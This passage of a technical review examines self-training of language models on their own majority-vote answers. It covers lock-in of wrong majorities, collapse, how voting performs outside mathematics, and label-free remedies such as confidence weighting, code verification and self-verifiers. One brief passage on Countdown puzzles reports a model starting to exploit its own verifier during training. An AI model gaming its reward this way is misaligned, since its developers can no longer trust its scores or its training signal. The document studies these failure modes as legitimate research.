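| Trained on the tested questions | Yes | No, apart from a few overlaps | No |
| Passes through the questions | 30 | Less than a quarter of one | About half of one at the peak |
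| Steps | About 1,900 | 26 | 400 to 600 at the peak |
| Questions per parameter update | 1 | 128 | 16 |

The amount of damage depends heavily on the model. Lin and colleagues used the same training settings for all their models, yet about 269 of the 500 MATH-500 problems degraded with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and only four with Qwen3-4B. Wilson and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B and also found little damage, so most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the Llama run. The studies still differ on improvement, since Lin and colleagues counted only two learned problems for Qwen3-4B. But that model's pass@1 rose by 36 points, almost entirely on problems that their definition of "learned" excludes, and some of those problems may well have had wrong majorities at first.

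Training on the tested questions could make repairs rarer, because a wrong majority label pushes the model towards the wrong answer on every pass, while a held-out question has no label of its own. Repairs are still possible. Wilson and colleagues point out that when TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly on MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, a net gain of 94 problems. Better formatting and memorized answers may account for part of that gain. Training on the tested questions does not explain lost majorities well, because a question with a right majority also has its own label, which pushes the model towards the right answer.

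The number of questions behind each update could explain both kinds of result. Wrong labels cancel only when an update combines many questions, and in small batches a question's own label has much more influence on the model's answer to it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model that did badly in the other study, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own label accounted for about 30% of the change in the model's answer with eight questions in a batch, compared with less than 1% with 64. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it accounted for 3.4% with eight. Lin and colleagues drew samples for eight questions at a time but updated the parameters after each question, so a single wrong label had far more influence, especially on Llama. He and colleagues also found that updating on one question at a time makes collapse happen earlier. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-4B was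 almost unharmed by the same training procedure.

The length of a training run matters mainly for collapse. The run by Wilson and colleagues ended after 6,656 questions, while SRT's accuracy on DAPO peaked after between 6,400 and 9,600. Even if both models would have collapsed at the same point, the shorter run would have shown little sign of it. Wilson and colleagues mention, but don't analyse, a sharp rise in the entropy of the vote-trained model's outputs after step 15. This may be an early sign of collapse, since SRT's collapsed model also produced text with very high entropy, but He and colleagues saw entropy fall as their model approached collapse.

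More passes over the training data give the model more time to learn a question's wrong label. The experiments with small training sets show that extra passes alone don't cause collapse.

### An experiment that would decide it

No published run separates these explanations, but an experiment with existing models and data could. Researchers could randomly split MATH-500 in half, train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on one half, and hold out the other. Some runs would update the parameters after every question and others after every 128, with the same total number of samples. Other runs would replace the repeated questions with fresh ones of similar difficulty. All runs would continue well past the point where SRT collapsed, and a run trained on gold labels would show how much damage comes from long training in general.

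At regular intervals, the researchers would sample several hundred answers to every problem in both halves and take the majority vote. They would count the majorities that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and record how often the same final answer won on unrelated problems. If training on a problem's own wrong label locks in the wrong answer, wrong majorities should survive more often in the half used for training. If the harm comes from training on other problems, both halves should lose right majorities at about the same rate. Smaller losses when each update combines 128 problems would support the cancellation account, and the same answer winning on many unrelated problems would indicate collapse.

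## Whether agreement tracks truth outside mathematics

Most of the training runs described so far used mathematics problems, which suit majority voting unusually well. A problem with a numerical answer has one correct result and practically unlimited wrong ones, so faulty solutions tend to scatter across different answers, and agreement on one answer is evidence that it is correct. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that for a Qwen3 model on the DAPO problems, the chance that the majority answer was right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell.

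This advantage can disappear in two ways. When a question has only a few possible answers, unrelated mistakes lead to the same few wrong ones. And on a question of fact, most wrong samples may repeat one common falsehood. For example, a model can name Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample, because there is no derivation that could go wrong in different ways.

### The same problems with four options

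Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, directly tested the effect of a short list of possible answers. They ran TTRL on AMC problems in their original form and again with four options, keeping the model and the training procedure the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free answers, but with four options it rose at first and later collapsed.

They attribute the difference to how widely wrong answers scatter, which they measure as reward accuracy minus label accuracy. This gap was 0.246 with free answers and 0.001 with four options. By the earlier formula for reward accuracy, it is the share of all samples that correctly get a reward of 0 even though their question has a wrong label. But the gap is also zero whenever all the samples on each question agree, so the collapse may partly explain the value near zero.

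Multiple-choice options may also make collapse easier, because "B" is a possible answer to every question. A habit of choosing B would produce coherent errors. Fan and colleagues don't report whether their model developed this habit.

The same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Average single-sample accuracy rose from 63.5% to 67.1%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed flat and the answers became much less varied. They call this a collapse too, although accuracy didn't fall. The result looks more like sharpening and resembles the small changes that TTRL produced on GPQA Diamond.

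Larger gains are possible on multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning on its majority answers, PaLM-540B beat its original vote on OpenBookQA, which is multiple-choice, though few of those majorities were wrong. The subject matters as well as the format. Every question in Bahuguna's GPQA experiment had four options, but voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 67% of the chemistry questions and only 37% of the biology questions. The biology figure is rough because there were just 19 questions.

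### Yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting where no program can check the answers. Their abstract counts five benchmarks, but the paper gives voting results for four:

- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions, from which they took 35 with yes-or-no answers.
- BoolQ, 100 factual questions.
- Com2Sense, 100 short scenarios that either make sense or don't.
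- Predict-the-Future, 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended.

The experiment used 25 samples per question from each of five models. The table compares each model's single-sample accuracy with its majority-vote accuracy, in per cent, at temperature 1. The paper omits one model on Com2Sense.

| Model | HLE | BoolQ | Predict-the-Future | Com2Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | 52.6 → 53.8 | – |
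| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 62.5 → 38.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 65.0 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 75.6 → 77.1 |

On the first three benchmarks, 25 times as much sampling changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +5.9 points. The benchmarks have so few questions that the vote's accuracy is uncertain by roughly 8 to 14 points either way. Small gains are therefore possible, but the results show no sign of a gain close to the 18 points that voting added for PaLM-540B on GSM8K.

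The large losses on Com2Sense are hard to believe. For two of the models, a fall of that size is possible only if an average of about 40% of the samples were right where the majority was wrong. A new batch of 25 samples would often reverse such narrow majorities. Yet when the researchers compared votes at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the winner changed in only 1.5% of cases on Com2Sense. The two accuracy figures may not come from samples scored in the same way.

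Across all four benchmarks, the winning answer changed in 2.9% of cases. Most wrong labels would therefore come from wrong modal answers, not unlucky draws. HLE probably overstates how common wrong modal answers are, because its creators discarded questions that leading models could already answer. On BoolQ, a more ordinary benchmark, the majority was wrong on 20% to 39% of questions, depending on the model.

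Four other rules did no better overall. One took the most confident answer, one weighted votes by stated confidence, and one weighted them by how popular the model expected each answer to be. The fourth, Surprisingly Popular, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. It can find the right answer when only a minority of voters know it and they expect to be outvoted, but samples from one model rarely include such a minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct.

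Self-consistency uses no verifier, so voting in mathematics can't help only because a verifier can filter out the wrong answers, which is the researchers' explanation. Their own measurements suggest that voting works on MATH because wrong answers seldom win there. They drew 200 samples on each of 128 problems from MATH and from AIME. A wrong answer won on at most 26% of the MATH problems, but on up to 76% of the AIME problems, depending on the model. Voting works on MATH even though the errors there were concentrated. On problems where a wrong answer won, the leading wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME.

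In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, SciQ and TriviaQA. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The share of mistakes that voting cannot correct is therefore higher in larger models.

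None of these experiments trained a model on its votes, so their implications for training are inferred. If training mainly makes a model give its majority answer more often, single samples would become about as accurate as the vote, which on these questions is hardly more accurate than a single sample was before training. Training on other questions also seems less likely to correct wrong majority answers than it is in mathematics, because a better method for one algebra problem often works on the next, while learning the capital of Australia doesn't help with the capital of Turkey.

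Both papers also compare errors across models. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also consistent errors of Llama-3.1-70B. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found more overlap in mathematics, where models that failed on the same MATH problem gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. These figures matter for committees of models, but in majority-vote training all the votes come from one model.

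### Molecules and programs

Voting can work well outside mathematics when the range of possible answers is large. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The model writes the molecule as a string of characters, so it can be wrong in many ways. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, it was right in about 30% of single samples. Two more stages of training on its own checked answers raised this to 43%. But a vote over nine samples from the earlier version matched or beat the final version's single samples in 8 of the 10 larger classes of reaction. The training examples were selected using recorded products, so the results show that votes are informative in this field but not that a model can safely train on them.

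Computer programs can also take many forms, and two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so counting identical answers doesn't work. For this reason, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did not test majority votes in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a small model with each of four rewards for confidence in its own text. The best reward reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of training with real tests. Scores under all four rewards later levelled off or declined, in one case to 9.3%. The average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and the model became more confident in both correct and incorrect programs. These results are a reason for caution about self-generated rewards on code, but they are not direct evidence about majority votes.

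*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods of counting votes by running the programs. The first method runs every sampled program on a set of test inputs, takes the most common output for each input, and rewards the programs that reproduce all of these outputs. The second uses the outputs of the program that agrees most with the rest as the target. Neither method needs the correct outputs. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, using the second method with 128 samples per problem in training.

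| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample correct | 30.8% | 36.9% |
| Majority vote correct | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| At least one of 64 samples correct | 48.9% | 45.0% |

In a separate run, accuracy on problems held out of training rose from 31.6% to 34.3%. The small declines may be due to chance, since the standard errors after training are about four points, but nothing suggests that the vote improved, as it did for Qwen models in mathematics. Launer and colleagues attribute this to samples that agree on wrong programs. For example, if most samples don't handle an empty list, they will all fail on it in the same way, and the error won't show if no test input is an empty list. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), which uses a similar reward, gives the same two warnings.

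### Averaging estimates

The clearest contrary evidence comes from numerical estimation. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each of eight questions 30 times. Five were Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of units of blood donated per day. The other three asked for a company's share price or subscriber count, given its earlier figures but not its name. Averaging a model's 30 estimates reduced the error in 23 of the 24 model-question pairs. On blood donations, Gemini's estimates were off by 17.2% on average, but their mean was off by only 1.1%.

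An average, however, has a guarantee that a vote lacks. If the true value is 100, estimates of 80 and 130 are off by 20 and 30, but their mean of 105 is off by only 5, because the errors partly cancel. Estimates of 120 and 130 are off by 25 on average, and so is their mean. In general,

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|$$

where $e_i$ is the error of the $i$-th estimate. The average can't do worse than the typical estimate, and it does better whenever some estimates are too high and others too low. In the one combination without improvement, Claude's estimates of an online retailer's share price evidently all missed on the same side.

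A vote on a fact has no such protection, because no answer lies halfway between Sydney and Canberra. So the fact that averaging helped in almost every case doesn't show that agreement tracks truth. The size of the improvement is more informative. In Brenne and Meske's figures, averaging reduced the error by a median of about 18%, and by under 10% in nine of the 24 combinations. They also warn that repeated sampling reinforces a systematic error when a model's estimates hardly vary.

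In a much larger study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found smaller gains from averaging. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. Averaging removes only the deviation. The model's average error accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

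All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error. The two studies used different models and error measures, and eight questions are too few to show how much averaging typically helps. Neither study trained a model on averaged estimates. Rewarding estimates close to the average would presumably reduce the spread but leave the shared error in place.

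### What to measure before training

Before using majority-vote training in a new field, a developer can test the model on a small set of questions with known answers. The most important figure is the share of questions on which the modal answer is wrong. If the true share is 30%, an estimate from 200 questions will usually be within about 6 percentage points of it. The questions should match the planned training set in subject, format and difficulty. In Fan and colleagues' work, changing only the format reversed the result, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are much more common on harder benchmarks.

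Wang and colleagues separate two causes of error, wrong modal answers and unlucky draws. Taking a second batch of samples for each question helps to tell them apart, because a new vote will often reverse the result of an unlucky draw.

The developer should also measure how concentrated the errors are, both within and across questions. Within a question, concentration is the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. The developer should measure it with the same prompt and reasoning mode as in training, because Althoubi found that turning reasoning on for open-ended questions cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of what it had been. To check for concentration across questions, someone has to read the wrong majority answers and look for a common cause, such as one false rule or a preference for one option. In the example, that means reading about 60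 questions.

No study has established how many majorities can be wrong before training on them does harm. TTRL worked on AIME 2024 even though most of its labels were wrong at the start, while one R-Zero model declined after a round in which most of its labels were right. The labelled questions are therefore worth keeping out of training and retesting at intervals, to see whether more majorities are changing from wrong to right than the reverse.

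## Whether a wrong majority can be detected or repaired without labels

A developer who has no questions with known answers can't make these measurements and has only the votes. As in Goodin and Estlund's 60 to 40 election, the votes don't show whether the majority is right. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question in 90% of its samples, a batch of 64 contains about 58 "yes" votes whether or not "yes" is correct.

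Let $s$ be an answer's long-run share of the model's samples, and $v$ the votes in a particular batch. Then

$$\Pr(\text{answer is true}\mid s, v)=\Pr(\text{answer is true}\mid s)$$

Drawing more samples only improves the estimate of $s$, the share of samples that give the majority answer. It doesn't show how often, across many questions, answers with that share are true. Perhaps 85 of every 100 answers that the model gives 90% of the time are true, but someone would have to check answers against a key to learn that number, and they still wouldn't know from it which 15 are false.

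Training on wrong majority answers can look healthy when the correct answers are unavailable. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The average share of votes for the majority answer rose steadily towards 100%, while the accuracy of the majority-vote labels stayed close to zero and test accuracy eventually fell to zero.

Every remedy assumes that right and wrong answers differ in something other than vote count, such as the model's confidence or the result of running a program.

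### Weighting votes by confidence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the model is more confident when its reasoning is correct. Their method, SCOPE, weights each sample's vote by the model's confidence, which it measures as how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token, averaged over each step of a solution and then over the steps. In their example, three of eight samples give a wrong answer and two give the correct one. The correct answer wins if the average confidence of its samples is more than 1.5 times that of the wrong answer's samples.

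The larger a wrong majority is, the more confident the model must be in its correct samples for confidence-weighted voting to overturn it. If 58 of 64 samples agree on a wrong answer and the other six are correct, the model must be almost ten times as confident in those six. That seems unachievable, given that PaLM-540B rated nearly all of its samples as similarly likely in the original self-consistency experiments.

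SCOPE also divides the samples into subgroups and labels each subgroup separately, using a weighted vote over a random redraw of the whole pool. When two answers are nearly tied, different subgroups can get different labels, so samples with the second-place answer also earn some reward. When one answer has 90% of the samples, nearly every subgroup gets the same label.

Across four models, SCOPE's average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than TTRL's. Confidence weights alone barely changed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024, which was 16.5% with TTRL and 16.7% with the weights added. Subgroups alone raised it to 20.4%, and using both raised it to 22.5%. This model's label accuracy rose from 25.4% with TTRL to 30.7% with SCOPE. SCOPE adds about 10% to the computation.

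*CoRE* combines the model's confidence with the similarity of the written reasoning. It links every pair of samples that share a final answer, and makes the link stronger if their texts are similar and the model was confident in both. It starts with equal weight on all samples and repeatedly shifts weight towards those with the strongest links to the rest. The answer that ends with the most weight becomes the label.

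Starting from equal weights favours large groups, and the paper works out what a smaller group needs to win. If $n$ correct samples compete with $m$ samples that share a wrong answer, the correct ones win when approximately

$$\frac{c_{\text{right}}}{c_{\text{wrong}}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

Here $c$ is the average similarity within a group, $\delta$ is the correct group's lead in average log probability per token, and $\tau$ is a parameter set to 0.25 in the experiments. For 8 correct samples to beat 24 wrong ones with no difference in confidence, the correct solutions would have to be 3.3 times as similar to one another as the wrong ones are. The confidence gap in the paper's data multiplies that threshold by about 0.29, to just below 1, so the correct group can win even if its solutions are only as similar to one another as the wrong ones are.

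A vote of 58 to 6 is harder to overturn. With the paper's settings, the similarity of two samples that share an answer lies between 0.55 and 1, so one group's similarity can be at most 1.8 times another's. Even with the same confidence gap, six correct samples would need a similarity about 3.3 times that of the majority to win. The formula can also let a small group of wrong samples defeat a correct majority if the model is more confident in its mistakes.

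Across 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. It did worse than voting in some combinations, including Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, where it scored 42.8% and voting scored 46.7%. The most direct evidence comes from two Qwen2.5-Math models before any training, where CoRE's labels were more accurate than the majority's for every number of samples. On those questions, it therefore corrected wrong majorities more often than it overturned right ones.

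### Letting the model choose among its answers

In a different paper also called *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues choose labels without counting votes. Their method, Self-Reflective TTRL, picks one sample for each distinct answer and shortens its reasoning to the main steps. The model then compares these candidates and selects the most plausible, which becomes the label. An answer with one vote is treated the same as an answer with 60. The method assumes that the model recognizes a correct solution more reliably than it produces one.

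Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8% with this method, 9.1 points more than with ordinary TTRL. The test has 30 problems, so the 9.1-point difference is just under three problems. The abstract also reports higher label accuracy, but the test scores are averages and don't show which majorities changed.

Reflection can also do harm. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a model several candidate answers and compared its choices with and without self-reflection. The model tended to follow the majority when it did not reflect, but did so much less often when it did, which lowered its accuracy when most of the candidates were right.

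### Smaller updates for unstable votes

Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO to guard against unlucky draws, assuming that a narrow majority is more likely to change in a fresh draw. The method trains on pairs of samples, one that matches the label and one that doesn't, and makes the matching sample more probable relative to the other. When the majority is narrow, it gives more weight to pairs in which the model already ranks the matching sample higher. These pairs need little correction, so the update tends to be smaller.

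No such caution applies to a stable wrong majority, because a 90% vote looks reliable. A further safeguard can even protect the wrong answer. When all the samples for a question agree, the program stores them, and if a later vote produces a different answer, it trains on the stored samples instead. This raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, but the rule also preserves unanimous mistakes.

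PC-Dr.DPO beat the strongest of three other label-free methods in 18 of 30 combinations of model and test, and tied with it in six. In two of those ties, every method collapsed.

TTRL-Guard, by Lin and colleagues, watches how votes change over time. A question's flip rate is the share of recent steps at which its majority answer changed. The method assumes that frequent flips signal a contest that the correct answer may still win, and it intervenes in three ways:

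- While the flip rate is high, it reduces the weight of the question's rewards.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples.
- If an answer was once contested and now has a firm majority, it skips some of the updates on that question, up to a quarter of all questions at each step.

Nearly all of these measures miss a wrong answer that leads 90 to 10 from the start. It never loses the lead, and the correct answer falls short of the quarter it needs for protection. The program slightly reduces the rewards on questions whose leading answer has never changed, but it does so for right and wrong answers alike and only for a limited number of steps. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when the model's initial accuracy is 30% to 70%. They also warn that the settings may need adjusting for each dataset, which is hard to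 do without labels.

### Checking answers with code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from outside the vote. In its method, T3RL, a second model turns each sample's reasoning into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output equals the sample's answer, the sample counts as five votes instead of one.

The interpreter's arithmetic is independent of the model whose votes it checks, but a language model writes the program after reading the sample's reasoning. The check therefore catches calculation errors well but is much weaker against a shared misunderstanding. If a sample sets up a problem correctly but multiplies 17 by 24 as 398, the program computes 408 and the sample fails the check. If the sample instead misread the problem and multiplied the wrong numbers, a program that follows its reasoning repeats the mistake and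 confirms the answer.

The default verifier, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, was right on about 73% to 75% of samples from three models. Fewer than 40% of the samples that passed were correct, mostly because so many samples were wrong to begin with. The paper's figures imply that a correct sample passed a little more than twice as often as a wrong one.

This limits how large a majority the check can overturn. About half of the correct samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passed, as did a little over a fifth of the wrong ones. With five votes for a sample that passed and one for a sample that failed, a correct sample was worth about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9. On a typical question, the correct answer can therefore beat a wrong answer with up to about 1.6 times as many samples. Even if every correct sample passed and every wrong one failed, the correct answer couldn't beat a majority more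 than five times its size.

T3RL's verification changed the label on 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. These are upper limits on the share of majorities it corrected, since a change can also replace a right label with a wrong one. Still, T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models and three tests, and the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%.

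Replacing the outside verifier with the model in training tested whether the verifier's independence matters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then reached only 16.7%, close to TTRL's score. Qwen3-4B did about equally well either way, scoring 39.8% when it checked itself and 40.0% with the outside verifier, compared with 36.4% for TTRL. The outside verifier solves under 2% of AIME problems by itself, so it can't have supplied the answers.

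The largest gain was on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For these puzzles, the verifier translates the solution into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checks whether they are consistent. A small model scored 52.1% before training with either method, 48.6% with TTRL and 78.5% with T3RL.

Verification needn't increase total token use. With 16 samples per question, T3RL scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 samples. When both used 64 samples, T3RL used 61% more tokens.

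### A verifier that learns from the votes

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as solver and verifier. The model draws 32 samples and takes the majority answer, then judges up to eight of the samples that gave that answer. The program drops the question if no more than half of these judgments are favourable, but it never replaces the majority answer with another.

The verifier's training labels also come from the vote. The model earns a reward for calling the majority answer correct and the least common answer wrong, so a question with a wrong majority trains it to approve the mistake. But the verifier learns from many questions. If most majorities are right, it can learn general signs of sound reasoning and then detect their absence in a wrong majority elsewhere. The method assumes that these signs carry over between questions, and the cancellation account makes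 a similar assumption about solving. A false rule that the model applies everywhere would cause errors in both solving and verification.

As Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained, the verifier went from rejecting about 22% of wrong samples to rejecting nearly 50%, while also rejecting about 5% of correct ones. Label accuracy reached about 90%, compared with 70% for TTRL. Filtering probably doesn't explain all of that difference. If 70 of 100 majorities are right, and the verifier drops half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, about 82% of the remaining labels are right. The rest of the gain suggests that the votes themselves improved.

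For the three models tested, accuracy on the first attempt was on average 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL. Training the model to judge and correct solutions seems to help even when the verifier's judgments aren't used to filter questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 65.1% with TTRL, 69.0% with the full method, and 67.1% when the program kept every question. When the researchers stopped training the verifier, the score was 64.6%, no better than with TTRL.

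A verifier that learns from votes can also collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined TTRL with an existing method for training a model to check its own work, the verifier came to reject nearly all solutions, including correct ones. The model's accuracy after correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero. CoVerRL avoids this collapse partly by training on equal numbers of majority and minority answers.

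### Puzzles that contain their own check

He et al. tested a model's judgment on Countdown, a task where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is (7 − 3) × 6. Finding it takes some search, but checking it takes only two small calculations.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model wrote solutions and judged them itself, and its judgments were used as the reward. Because there was no vote, a correct solution could earn a reward even if every other sample was wrong. Both models became more accurate than they did with an entropy-based reward. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own verifier, but then recovered and stayed above 50% while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

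Although the verifier here is not independent of the solver, it works because the puzzle states the conditions a solution must meet, and the model can usually tell whether they hold. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two wordings of the verification prompt. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

A few lines of code could check every Countdown solution exactly and provide perfect rewards without an answer key. Most competition problems can't be checked this way. If a problem asks how many ways there are to seat eight guests, it is impossible to tell whether 12 is right by looking at the number alone.

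### Repair or delay

The methods differ most in what they do to a wrong answer that wins nearly every vote.

| Method | Effect on a stable wrong majority | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Replaces it if the minority is confident enough | Label accuracy up from 25.4% to 30.7% |
| CoRE | Replaces it if the minority is confident and similar enough | More accurate labels before training |
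| Self-Reflective TTRL | Replaces it if the model prefers another candidate | Average test accuracy |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Little or none | Share of initially solved problems kept |
| TTRL-Guard | Skips some updates if the answer was once contested | Problems degraded and learned |
| T3RL | Replaces it if enough of the minority passes the check | Label changed on 5% to 13% of questions |
| CoVerRL | Drops the question | Nearly half of wrong samples caught |

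Higher label accuracy during training does not by itself show that a method repairs wrong majorities, because labels become more accurate whenever the model improves. Ordinary majority-vote training also repairs some wrong majorities, as Wilson and colleagues' 20-step run showed, so a method deserves credit only for repairing more of them than ordinary training does.

Lin and colleagues compared four of the methods on the same models. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

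| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| CoVerRL | 27.6 | 43.3 | 58.0 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard's clearest lead over TTRL is on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where its average was 3.2 points higher. About two thirds of that lead comes from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of between two and three problems.

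Lin and colleagues also tracked individual problems, using the categories from their study of TTRL. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 60.2% of problems degraded with TTRL and 28.0% with TTRL-Guard, though elsewhere they give TTRL's share for the same model and test as 53.8%. Their ratios of learned to degraded problems imply that the learned share was about 0.2% with TTRL and 0.8% with TTRL-Guard, or one and four problems out of 500. Their definition of "learned" misses many improvements, but the drop in degraded problems is still much larger than the rise in learned ones. TTRL-Guard mainly kept the model from losing right answers and repaired very few wrong ones.

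Consistent with this, average accuracy on problems in the "always wrong" category didn't change under any of the methods, including SCOPE and CoVerRL. This doesn't rule out repairs, because a repaired problem would have left the category, but it does show that the methods made no progress towards repairing the problems that remained.

Wang and colleagues tracked which MATH-500 problems two models solved as they trained with PC-Dr.DPO. By the end of training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems that the initial majority vote got right, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved almost all of them. Both models also solved some problems that the initial vote got wrong. Since PC-Dr.DPO does little to correct wrong modal answers, these improvements more likely came from training on other questions.

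### Abstention and early stopping

The simplest safeguard is to abstain, leaving a question out of the update when its vote looks unreliable. Abstaining saves little computation because the program has already drawn the samples by then. Its main drawback is that it loses the training signal from questions whose majority was right.

Pan and colleagues discarded questions on which the majority answer had less than 10% or 20% of the samples. Label accuracy was higher at first but fell back to TTRL's level, because training made the samples agree and fewer questions stayed below the threshold. A much stricter threshold would remove more wrong labels, but a wrong answer with 95% of the votes would still pass any threshold that most right answers pass. A stricter threshold would also remove most of what the model can learn from, because the total advantage of the rewarded samples, before any division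 by the standard deviation, is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the majority's share. At 90% agreement, this advantage is about a third of its value at 50%.

Skipping updates based on a question's history works somewhat better. When Lin and colleagues used only TTRL-Guard's rule for skipping updates, average accuracy was 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than with TTRL on the three models.

Early stopping protects against collapse but not against individual wrong labels. The developer tests the model at intervals on a small labelled set and keeps the version with the best score. Wang and colleagues reported the final model's accuracy because a user without labels doesn't know when the decline begins. In the SRT runs, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, which suggests that a small labelled set can show when the peak occurs if its questions resemble the intended use.

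Testing 200 questions with four samples each takes 800 samples. SRT draws 512 per training step, so a test every 50 steps adds about 3% to the sampling. Finding or writing 200 reliable answers takes more effort. With the correlations typical of mathematics benchmarks, the standard error of each score is nearly 3 percentage points. Comparing versions of the model on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but the test will still detect a ten-point drop much more reliably than a two-point drop.

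He and colleagues suggest that accelerated runs continued until collapse, when reward accuracy drops below 1%, can also guide when to stop training. For seven models, these trial runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training with correct answers. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no labels, although calculating reward accuracy requires the correct answers. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when the settings changed, but the number of steps before collapse did not. A trial run can therefore help a developer choose a model, but it doesn't give the step at which to stop the real run.

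Early stopping also can't undo lock-in. The checkpoint with the best average score still gives every wrong answer that was locked in by then, and checking it against 200 labelled questions reveals such errors only on those questions.
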